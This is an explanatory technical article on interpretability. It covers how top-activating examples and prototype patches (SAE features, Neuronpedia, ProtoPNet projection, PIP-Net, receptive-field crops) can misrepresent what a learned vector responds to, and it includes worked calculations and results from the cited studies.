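# Displayed Examples as Explanations of Learned Vectors

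## What a learned vector is and how examples are shown for it

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Each list is a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A learned vector is a point or direction in this space that training has set. The network compares new inputs with the learned vector to produce a number called the activation, which is high when the match is strong.

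Nobody can read a learned vector directly. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, a single vector has 768 unlabelled entries. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, therefore represent a vector with a displayed example, which is a real image patch or text passage that usually matches the vector strongly. The example has many more properties than those that affect the vector's activation. A photograph of a bird's head has a colour, a shape, a background and a degree of blur, and the activation could depend on any of them. A mismatch occurs when the property a viewer notices in the example does not govern the vector's activation or its effect.

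### An activation worked by hand

Three numbers are enough to produce a mismatch. Suppose the learned vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the network compares by dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. For the input (3, 4, 12) this gives

$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 + 0 \times 12 = 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5.$$

A reader would probably notice the 12 in this input first, but it contributes nothing to the activation. Changing the 12 to 0 or 1,000 leaves the activation at 5, whereas changing the 4 to 0 lowers it to 1.8.

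The input (0, 6.25, 0) also has an activation of 5, since 0.8 × 6.25 = 5, even though the angle between it and the previous input is about 72 degrees. Both inputs lie on the plane where the activation is 5. This plane contains every input whose first two entries *a* and *b* satisfy 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* = 5, whatever the third entry is. Real images and sentences produce only some of the points on such a plane, and which ones they produce depends on the dataset.

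### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

The simplest vector to inspect is a neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) treats a neuron as a vector with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so its dot product with the network's internal vector is the entry at that position. The network's design fixes the position, and training determines which inputs produce a large number there.

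Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then takes part in several combinations.

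Even without superposition, training can favour a neuron that responds to more than one kind of input. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on for one kind only, the model's average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it switches on for two kinds, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Displayed examples of such a neuron can be accurate but misleading, as when a display for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars shows ten cat faces.

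A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a small network that rewrites another network's internal vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write it as two equations, an encoder and a decoder. Spelled out for each feature *i*, they are:

$$z_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

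Here *x* is the vector that the language model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). The encoder takes the dot product of *x* with each feature's encoder vector *e*<sub>i</sub>, as in the worked example, and adds a bias *b*<sub>i</sub>. It then applies the function σ (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0) to get the feature's activation *z*<sub>i</sub>, which is zero for most features. The decoder multiplies each active feature's decoder vector *d*<sub>i</sub> by its activation, then adds the scaled vectors and a constant *c*, the decoder's bias, to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Training brings *x̂* closer to *x* while keeping the number of active features small. Bricken and colleagues used a slightly different form, which subtracts the decoder's bias from *x* before encoding. They applied it to a layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512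 to 131,072 features.

Each feature thus has an encoder vector, which helps determine how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which is scaled by that activation and added to the reconstruction. Suppose a feature has the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), a bias of −2 and the decoder vector (0, 0, 1). Both inputs from the worked example give it an activation of 3, so it adds (0, 0, 3) to the reconstruction each time. Its activation depends only on the first two entries of the input, but it changes only the third entry of the reconstruction. For this reason, Liu and Deng define a feature as the pair of vectors. This example exaggerates the difference between the two vectors, which Liu and Deng found to be closely aligned in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

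### Three ways of showing examples

In some image classifiers the display is part of the design. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. Its first layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid of positions, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each. The vector at one position is a latent patch. The network also learns ten prototypes per species, which are vectors of the same length as a latent patch. It scores a photograph by how close its latent patches lie to each prototype:

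$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon},$$

where *d* is the distance between the latent patch and the prototype, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when *d* is zero. The network keeps the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype, and a weighted sum of these decides the species. A photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, for instance, scored 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

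Where a learned vector has a zero, the dot product ignores the input's entry, but distance still counts it. If (0.6, 0.8, 0) were a prototype, its zero would mean that the third entry of a good match should also be near zero. The input (3, 4, 12) would then be 12.6 away and (0, 6.25, 0) only 5.5 away, though both have a dot product of 5 with it.

ProtoPNet replaces each trained prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of the same species, a step called prototype projection. It can then show the user a piece of that image as an explanation of the form "this part of your bird looks like that part of a known one". Earlier prototype networks used a decoder to draw a picture from the vector, and Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, point out that nothing guaranteed a realistic picture. Chen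 and colleagues stress that ProtoPNet's explanations come from the computation the network performs. This is true of the prototype and its score, but not of what a person sees in the patch.

For language models, the usual practice is to collect a feature's activating examples and write a label, a short description of what they share. In examples from *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" might be labeled "mathematics", and one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" might be labeled "typos". *DECODE* puts the typical size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many to read by hand, so one language model, the explainer, writes the labels and another, the scorer, tests them. Training an SAE produces features without names, so a label can be checked for how much of the evidence it fits, but nobody can look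 up the correct one.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens of text. They gave the explainer 40 passages per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked. One feature's passages included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described the feature as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return. They put the cost at $200 per million features.

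Public dictionaries store this information for every neuron or feature of a model. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin, lets users search more than 50 million features and other vectors. Its *Introduction* reports 8.6 million neurons from 10 models. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the page for a feature includes its top-activating examples (the inputs in a dataset with the highest activations), automatic labels, some with scores, and the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Visitors can vote on a label, add their own, or type in new text to see whether the feature activates.

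The Neuronpedia entry for feature 5310 in layer 28 of the model Gemma-2-9B has labels from three language models. One is "scientific phrases that indicate the presence of a significant characteristic or outcome", another is "a/an followed by descriptive noun", and the third describes words that follow an article and carry positive sentiment. The tokens that the feature promotes most include "relevance", "appeal" and "implications". The entry gives a density of 0.617%, which is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. The page draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the density comes from the same text, the feature was active on roughly 19,000 of those tokens, and a visitor who reads a few dozen examples sees a very small fraction of them.

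### Why people use examples, and what they infer from them

One alternative to dataset examples is to synthesise an image that drives the activation as high as possible. *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, argues that this method separates what causes an activation from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. A dataset example cannot do that by itself, but it is real, so the viewer sees an input the network could plausibly receive in use. Dataset examples also take little compute to find, because a single run over a dataset yields them for every unit. Anyone can inspect a photograph or a sentence without training in the mathematics.

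The ease of reading is also where the risk lies, because a viewer can pass from one look at a display to any of four claims:

1. This example activates the vector.
2. The part the viewer notices is the reason.
3. Similar inputs activate the vector, and others do not.
4. The vector affects the network's output accordingly.

Each needs its own test, since a vector can pass one and fail another. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that was labeled "belt" but responds to the expression "under someone's belt". The label passed the checks on existing text, because strongly activating passages contained belts and few unrelated passages scored high. But new sentences that a language model wrote from the label alone did not reliably activate the feature.

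The easiest thing to check is whether an example activates the vector, since one only has to run it through the network and read the activation. But when the example is an excerpt, its activation may depend on words that were left out. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, computed activations on 256 tokens and showed the explainer only 32. Running the excerpt alone would show whether it still activates the vector.

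Testing whether the noticed part is the reason requires changing only that part. In the worked example, this means replacing the 12, seeing no change, and then replacing the 4. Looking at more examples of the same sort is a weak substitute. If every displayed bird with a red head also sits in front of green leaves, even a hundred such photographs cannot show whether the reason is the head or the leaves.

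Bricken and colleagues tested both halves of the claim about similar inputs on a feature for Arabic script. They first measured how often the text was Arabic when the feature was active. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and this share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at the strongest. They then measured how often the feature was active when the text was Arabic, and found that it missed some Arabic text, such as several instances of the prefix "al-" where another feature was active instead. A page of top-activating examples would not show the non-Arabic text at weak activations or the missed prefixes.

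The choice of dataset can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT were about the meaning of songs when they came from a set of Quora questions. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date, and those from a collection of novels had characters pulling documents, cards or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or a pocket. Each set looks coherent, so a viewer who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it. This is a good reason to test a label on text from another source. Neuronpedia's test box serves a related purpose. When Neuronpedia added support for SAEs, its developers explained that maximum activating examples "can be misleading".

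None of this shows what the vector does to the output. An SAE learns only from internal vectors, so a feature could in theory reflect a pattern in the data that the network doesn't use, as Bricken and colleagues recognised. They checked this by setting the Arabic feature's activation to zero and running the rest of the model, and the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. Liu and Deng make the general point that activating examples are correlational, because they show when a feature is active but not what would change without it.

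Some features are easier to describe by their outputs than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the inputs that activate it. The input and output descriptions can also agree only in part. All three labels that Neuronpedia lists for feature 6548 in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B are about density. The tokens the feature promotes most include "densities" and "density", but it promotes "packs" and "Denny" almost as strongly.

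## Replacing a trained prototype with a training patch

ProtoPNet learns each prototype as a vector in the network's internal space that helps to tell species apart. Usually no photograph produces exactly that vector, so there is no image to show a user. Prototype projection solves this by replacing the vector with that of the nearest training patch of the same species. Researchers still use the step. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the link between abstract vectors and examples that a person can check, and the network in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) repeats it every few training cycles.

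### How a photograph gets its scores

In ProtoPNet's similarity score, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), the constant ε sets the top of the scale. Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, use the same formula with ε = 10⁻⁴, which gives these scores:

| Squared distance *d*² | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | log(1 / 0.0001) | 9.21 |
| 0.1 | log(1.1 / 0.1001) | 2.40 |
| 1 | log(2 / 1.0001) | 0.69 |

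The score drops steeply close to the prototype and slowly further out. It falls by 6.8 points between an exact match and a squared distance of 0.1, but by only 1.7 between 0.1 and 1. Inverting the formula with this ε converts the clay-colored sparrow's scores of 3.954 and 1.447 against the two head prototypes to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

The network keeps only the highest score for each prototype, an operation called max pooling, so a wing prototype can match a wing anywhere in the photograph, and a second good match adds nothing. For each species, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 remaining scores. This sum is the species' logit, the raw number from which the network computes that species' probability. When Chen and colleagues gave the network a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, the bird's head scored 6.499 and its wing 4.392 against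 prototypes of that species, and both scores raised the species' logit.

### Training, projection and refitting

Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the prototypes and the layers that produce the latent patches, while the last layer stays fixed. Its weight is 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus weighted amounts of a cluster cost and a separation cost:

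$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \|z-p\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \|z-p\|^2.$$

*n* is the number of training photographs, *z* runs over the latent patches of photograph *i*, and *P*<sub>*y*<sub>i</sub></sub> is the set of prototypes for the species in that photograph. The cluster cost falls when every photograph has at least one patch near a prototype of its species. The separation cost falls when all of a photograph's patches are far from every prototype of other species.

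The training photographs are labelled only by species, so neither cost takes account of heads or wings. Foliage that appears behind only one species would lower both costs just as well as a distinctive beak would. The cluster cost counts only the nearest prototype for each photograph. If a prototype is never the nearest, this cost does not pull it towards any patch, and it may end up far from all of them.

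The second stage is prototype projection, which in symbols is

$$p \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_k} \|z - p\|,$$

where *p* is a prototype of species *k* and *Z*<sub>k</sub> is the set of latent patches from all training photographs of that species. Suppose the trained prototype is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the species has two latent patches, (0.5, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0). Their squared distances from the prototype are 0.02 and 0.25, so the prototype becomes (0.5, 0.8, 0.1). A patch from another species at (0.6, 0.8, 0.1) would be nearer still, at 0.01, but the rule excludes it.

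Even this small move changes some scores greatly. A new photograph with a latent patch at (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 9.21 before the projection and 3.93 after it. The score of a photograph whose nearest patch is (0.6, 0.8, 1) hardly changes, rising from 0.69 to 0.80.

The third stage trains only the last layer, keeping the prototypes and earlier layers fixed. A penalty on the size of the weights between each prototype and other species pushes those weights from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B". This stage also recovers some accuracy, and training can cycle through all three stages several times.

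The finished networks classified birds about as well as ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues compared six pairs of networks, one in each pair with the prototype layer and one without. The prototype version's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points higher (78.0% against 75.1%) to 3.5 points lower (78.0% against 81.5%). These figures reflect the whole design, so they don't isolate any accuracy lost to projection.

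### The projection theorem

Chen and colleagues also proved a theorem about when projection leaves a prediction unchanged. Take a photograph that the network classifies correctly before projection. For any prototype, let *b* be its vector before projection, *a* its vector after, and *z* the photograph's latent patch nearest to *b*. The theorem assumes the following:

1. The patch *z* is still the photograph's nearest patch after the prototype has moved to *a*.
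2. The prototypes move only a little. For some number δ between 0 and 1, every prototype of the correct species satisfies ‖*a* − *b*‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1)‖*z* − *b*‖ and ‖*z* − *b*‖ ≤ √(1−δ). Every prototype of another species satisfies ‖*a* − *b*‖ ≤ θ‖*z* − *b*‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
3. Every species has the same number of prototypes, *m*.
4. The last layer's weights are 1 between a prototype and its own species and 0 elsewhere.

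Under these assumptions, the correct species' logit falls by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and no other logit rises by more than the same amount. If the top two logits are at least 2Δ<sub>max</sub> apart, the prediction cannot change.

For δ between 0 and 1, the product (1+δ)(2−δ) lies between 2 and 2.25. With ten prototypes per species, the top two logits must therefore differ by at least 13.9, and by 16.2 in the worst case, when δ is 0.5. A gap of 13.9 is an average lead of 1.39 on each of the ten prototypes. The two sparrow heads differed by 2.5, so a clear photograph might well meet this condition.

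It may seem odd that the required gap does not shrink towards zero when the prototypes barely move. The reason is visible in the bound for one prototype of the correct species. Its score falls by

$$\log\frac{\|z-a\|^2+\epsilon}{\|z-b\|^2+\epsilon} + \log\frac{\|z-b\|^2+1}{\|z-a\|^2+1}.$$

The limit on movement keeps the first term at or below log(1+δ). The second term is at most log(2−δ), because its numerator is at most 2−δ and its denominator is at least 1. But the denominator equals 1 only if the prototype lands exactly on *z*, and the score would then rise. The bound adds two worst cases that cannot happen together, so the real change may be much smaller than 13.9 suggests.

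The theorem's other conditions are stricter than they look. With δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct species may move at most 22% of its distance to the photograph's nearest patch. If that patch coincides with the prototype, as in the example where the score fell from 9.21 to 3.93, the theorem allows no movement. Each of the ten prototypes of the correct species must also have a patch within a squared distance of 1, and a tail prototype might not have one when a branch hides the tail. The theorem also assumes weights of 0 where the first training stage uses −0.5, and the third stage changes the weights again. The theorem therefore covers a simplified version of the projection step, not the finished classifier.

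The theorem's conditions concern only distances, weights and logits. They would hold just as well if *a* came from a photograph of a car, provided that the vector lay close enough to *b*. The theorem can guarantee that the replacement does not change a prediction, but it gives no information about how a viewer should interpret the patch.

### What projection secures and what it leaves open

After projection, the prototype is exactly the internal vector of the displayed patch, so that patch scores the maximum of 9.21 when the source photograph is run through the network again. The example therefore activates the vector by construction, whereas other kinds of display require a separate check. This holds as long as the earlier layers stay fixed, as they do in the third stage. Training those layers further requires a new projection.

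The displayed patch does not show which of its properties produces a high score in other photographs. Suppose the network's layers respond to the shape of a bird's head and discard its colour. A red head and a blue head of the same shape then have the same latent patch, and both score 9.21. If projection selects the red head for display, a viewer will probably conclude that the network responds to red heads. The viewer would be wrong even though the vector matches the patch exactly. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this problem by measuring how much visual characteristics contribute to the similarity between a patch and a prototype. The latent patch can also depend on pixels outside the crop that the viewer sees.

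The choice of patch also depends on how the designers measure distance. In the three-number example, the patch (0.3, 0.4, 0) is further from the prototype than (0.5, 0.8, 0.1), but it points in the same direction as the prototype. A network that compares vectors by the angle between them would display the first patch instead. *Geodesic Prototype Matching via Diffusion Maps for Interpretable Fine-Grained Recognition* (2025) still requires the patch to come from the same class, but finds the nearest one in a transformed space, so it can also choose a different patch for the same trained prototype.

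The prototypes of one class can also become nearly identical. According to Jia and colleagues, the classification loss tends to pull all the latent patches of a class towards their average late in training, and the prototypes follow. Projection could then return ten near-copies of one patch. If a species' head and wing have almost the same latent vector, tiny differences would decide which one is displayed, and the viewer would read meaning into a nearly random choice.

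### Drawing the prototype with a decoder

Before ProtoPNet, *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) left each learned prototype vector unchanged and generated a picture from it. The network contains an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. For handwritten digits, the encoder turned 784 pixels into 40 numbers. The network learned 15 prototypes in that 40-dimensional space, each standing for a whole image, and the decoder turned them into pictures. The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, about the same as comparable networks without prototypes.

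Two terms in the training loss keep these prototypes close to the data. The first is the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest encoded training image, and the second is the average squared distance from each encoded image to its nearest prototype. When Li and colleagues removed the first term, which draws prototypes towards images, the decoded pictures no longer looked real. ProtoPNet's cluster cost resembles the second term, which draws images towards prototypes. Projection serves the same purpose as the first term but makes the match exact.

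A decoded picture can reveal that a network ignores a feature, which a real patch would hide. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise the angle from which an image shows a car, using cars of many colours. All the decoded prototypes came out in the same average colour, so the researchers concluded that colour did not matter to the network. This makes sense, because a decoder trained to minimise squared error will output the average colour when the vector contains no information about colour. A real training image would have shown a car of one particular colour, suggesting that colour did matter.

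Missing detail is weaker evidence, though. The decoded prototypes for pictures of clothing lacked stripes and collars. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network had learned to rely on outlines, but the decoder might have failed to draw details that were present in the vector. Chen and colleagues report that the method does not produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs, which is one reason they replaced the decoder with projection.

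A viewer also can't tell from a clear picture how the network uses a prototype. One of the digit prototypes looked like a 2, and its weights were −2.69 for 2, −4.14 for 8 and −4.82 for 7. In this network, a more negative weight means that closeness to the prototype counts more towards that digit, so closeness to this prototype counted more towards a 7 than a 2. Li and colleagues noticed that the 2 would look like a 7 if its tail were hidden, but a viewer would be unlikely to guess the connection without seeing the weights.

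Some networks combine a decoder with real examples. Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2020) did this in *P2ExNet* for time series such as pen movements and sensor readings. They measured the distance between each prototype and the nearest real patch in networks trained with and without the decoder. Without it, the distance grew on five of eight datasets, from 0.0099 to 0.5887 for pen movements, and shrank on the other three. Each trained network has its own scale of distances, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but a decoder evidently doesn't guarantee that prototypes stay close to real data.

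Mercier and colleagues also pasted decoded prototypes into the original series. On the FordA dataset, the prediction stayed the same in 99.92% of cases when they used the prototypes that most supported it, and in 23.09% when they used those that counted most against it. The decoded patches therefore carried information about the class, but pasting in a whole patch does not identify which of its properties affected the prediction.

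### Networks without projection

The simplest alternative is to leave the prototype unchanged and still show the nearest training example. Peng and colleagues do this in ProtoSolo, which compares whole feature maps (each the grid of values that one filter produces across an image), whereas ProtoPNet compares patches. They report that projection changes the network abruptly and lowers accuracy in both ProtoSolo and ProtoPNet, and that the prototypes stay very similar to training features without projection.

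Their design improves accuracy, but the displayed example only approximates the prototype. On the scale above, an example at a squared distance of 0.1 from the prototype would score 2.40 against it, while an exact match would score 9.21. Because the score falls steeply with distance, the mismatch is a concern even when the two are close by most measures. A designer could address this by printing the example's own score beside the picture.

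The network PIP-Net has no stored prototype vectors to project. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) calls PIP-Net's prototypes indirect, in contrast to the explicit vectors of ProtoPNet. In *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), each prototype has one channel of the network's output. At every position in the image, the softmax function turns the channel values into positive numbers that add up to 1, and a channel's highest value across all positions measures how strongly its prototype is present. To show what a prototype stands for, Nauta and colleagues display the ten image patches with the highest values for its channel, much as one would for a neuron.

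The PIP-Net paper uses clip art to illustrate a mismatch that the network is designed to avoid. Suppose one class consists of pictures that contain a sun or a dog, and the other of pictures with neither. A network that learns only from class labels can separate the classes with one prototype that responds to both suns and dogs. If ProtoPNet learned such a prototype, projection would have to choose a sun patch or a dog patch, and someone who saw only the sun patch couldn't tell that the prototype also responds to dogs. PIP-Net's training starts without class labels. It makes two altered versions of the same image, with changes that a person would consider minor, and rewards the network for assigning matching patches to the same prototype. A second term in the loss stops the network from assigning every patch to a single prototype.

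Nauta and colleagues tested the result on bird photographs with marked body parts. For each prototype, they took the ten highest-scoring patches and measured how often the same part appeared in them. The average on test images was 0.46 for ProtoPNet and 0.93 for the best version of PIP-Net. PIP-Net reached only 0.65 with the same type of base network as ProtoPNet, so much of the difference came from a newer base network. A prototype for "anything bright blue" would also score poorly on this measure, although a person would understand it at once.

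Mixed prototypes still occur. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows a PIP-Net prototype that combines throats and heads of different colours. The softmax also makes each channel's final value depend on all the others. With three channels, the raw values (2, 0, 0) give the first prototype a score of 0.79, while (5, 5, 0) give it only 0.50, even though its own raw value is higher. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) uses this dependence to bound what other prototypes can contribute. If one prototype scores 0.9 at some position, the others' scores there sum to 0.1. PIP-Net's top patches are thus places where a prototype's channel was high relative to the others, which may be partly because the other channels were low.

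### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

If a prototype's picture explained how a network recognises birds, one would expect the choice of pictures to matter a great deal. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested this on ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet that uses projection and builds on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They replaced the prototypes of bird classifiers with patches from other photographs, either of bird species outside the dataset or of cars, and measured accuracy on the original 200 species:

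| Base network | Usual bird prototypes | Birds of other species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

Random guessing would give 0.5% accuracy. The largest drop in accuracy was 6.7 points, in the smallest network. CaiT's accuracy was practically the same whether the new prototypes came from birds or cars. One explanation for a correctly identified least auklet, a small seabird, relied mainly on the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4.

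A likely explanation is that a classifier can use prototypes as reference points, whatever they depict. Similarity to a varied set of fixed vectors may be enough to separate 200 species, as long as the last layer's weights suit those vectors. If so, high accuracy is not evidence that the network responds to the features a person sees in a patch.

An obvious objection is that nobody builds a bird classifier this way. Ordinary projection in ProtoPNet and ProtoViT takes patches only from images of the right class, and training has already drawn prototypes towards such patches. The choice of images also affected accuracy, which fell by 9 to 16 points when Baniecki and Biecek used car photographs in an otherwise normal projection step. They conclude that prototype networks deserve no more trust by design than opaque ones. The accuracy figures cannot support a conclusion that broad, because a network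 that works with car patches may still, in its ordinary form, have a head prototype that responds to heads.

Restricting projection to the right class guarantees only that a sparrow prototype comes from a photograph of a sparrow. The patch may still show a twig, and a mismatch is possible even if it shows the head. Some later networks share prototypes between classes and drop the restriction. Chen and colleagues also found that some prototypes matched background. They removed many of these by discarding any prototype whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of species. This would miss a prototype that matched a twig found only behind sparrows, because its nearest patches would all come from one species.

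## Choosing the pixels to show for a prototype

After projection, a prototype's vector is identical to that of one latent patch. The patch occupies one position in a 7-by-7 grid, so the designers need a rule for cropping the matching region from the source photograph. Several later networks reused ProtoPNet's code, including its rule for doing this. The rule often selects pixels that have little effect on the score and can leave out pixels that matter.

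### From 49 scores to a crop

Comparing a prototype with every latent patch of a photograph gives a 7-by-7 similarity map. Chen and colleagues enlarge (upsample) this map to the size of the photograph. They keep the pixels at or above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map and draw the smallest rectangle that encloses them. The part of the photograph inside that rectangle is the displayed example.

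In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of the map covers 32 by 32 pixels (224/7 = 32), or 1,024 pixels. The photograph has 50,176 pixels, and the cut keeps about 2,500 of them, roughly the area of two and a half cells. If these pixels form a compact blob, the crop is 50 to 60 pixels across.

A percentile cut keeps the same number of pixels whether the best score is 6 or 0.6, so the size of the crop doesn't indicate how strong the match is or how large an area the network relies on. If two distant cells have nearly equal scores, the kept pixels can form two clusters, and the rectangle around them also includes everything in between.

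The enlarged map also looks more detailed than it is. Bicubic interpolation computes all 50,176 of its values from the original 49, filling the gaps with smooth curves. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, warn that non-experts may mistake the result for a pixel-by-pixel estimate of importance. They also point out that upsampling assumes each cell describes the pixels at the same relative position. If a network swapped rows and columns in an internal layer, the crop would come from the wrong place. Ordinary image networks keep a rough spatial order, so the more practical problem is that a latent patch can depend on pixels outside its own cell.

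### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can affect it. A convolutional layer usually computes each output from a 3-by-3 neighbourhood in the layer below, so two such layers in a row cover 5 by 5 pixels. A pooling layer that merges each 2-by-2 block into one value doubles the distance between neighbouring positions, so every later convolution reaches twice as far. In general, a layer that covers *k*-by-*k* positions widens the field by (*k* − 1) times the spacing, in pixels, between neighbouring positions in its input.

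VGG16, one of the base networks that Chen and colleagues used, has five blocks of 3-by-3 convolutions, each followed by pooling. The rule gives these widths:

| Block | Convolutions | Field width after pooling | Spacing after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 2 | 2 | 16 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 3 | 3 | 44 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 4 | 3 | 100 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 5 | 3 | 212 pixels | 32 pixels |

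The latent patch at the centre of the grid can therefore depend on 212 × 212 = 44,944 pixels, about 18 times as many as the cut keeps. In a corner of the grid, the edge of the photograph limits the field to 122 × 122 pixels. Averaged over all 49 positions, the field covers 52.5% of the photograph, which matches the figure Carmichael and colleagues report for VGG16. They report 70.4% for VGG19 and 100% for the deeper networks that most ProtoPNet variants use. They ask whether it is fair to show about 5% of a photograph when every pixel can contribute to the vector.

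PixPNet takes its latent patches from earlier layers, where the receptive fields are smaller. It also replaces upsampling with a map that spreads each cell's score over the cell's whole receptive field. Smaller fields reduce accuracy somewhat. With a shortened VGG13, the average field covered 9.7% of the photograph and accuracy on birds was 75.3%. With the full VGG19, the average field covered 70.4% and accuracy was 80.1%.

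Carmichael and colleagues tested the two kinds of map by starting from a random image and restoring the photograph's pixels, most important first. With VGG19, they had to restore 43% of the pixels to recover the original score when they ranked pixels by their own map, and 93% when they used the upsampled map. The test somewhat favours their method, because restoring the whole receptive field of a latent patch always restores its score.

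A receptive field shows only which pixels *can* matter. Some of them may have almost no effect, so measuring their influence requires a different method.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Upsampling uses the positions of the scores but ignores the layers that produced them. Other methods work backwards through those layers from the highest score to give each pixel an importance. Suppose that score is 2*p* + 5*q*, where pixel *p* lies inside the cell that upsampling highlights and pixel *q* lies outside it. The gradient, which is how much the score changes per unit change in a pixel, is 2 for *p* and 5 for *q*. If *p* = 4 and *q* = 1, multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives 8 and 5, which add up to the score of 13.

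Real networks are nonlinear, so their gradients can vary erratically between similar images. SmoothGrad reduces this variation by averaging the gradients over several copies of the photograph with random noise added. Relevance propagation instead divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn, using rules that aim to preserve the total. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) adds a rule for the layer that compares latent patches with prototypes.

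*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a network that uses its prototypes as the branching points of a decision tree. ProtoTree sets all but the highest cell of the similarity map to zero before upsampling. The photographs came from CUB (11,788 pictures of 200 bird species) and Stanford Cars (16,185 pictures of 196 car models).

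Their deletion test blacks out the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much of the original score remains at the same grid position. They deleted up to 2% of the photograph, about the area of one cell, in steps of 0.1%, and averaged the remaining share over the steps. A good map gives a low value, since the pixels it ranks highest should be the ones that matter. For the photographs from which the prototypes came, the averages were:

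| Network and photographs | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), birds | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), birds | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cars | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50), birds | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50), cars | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

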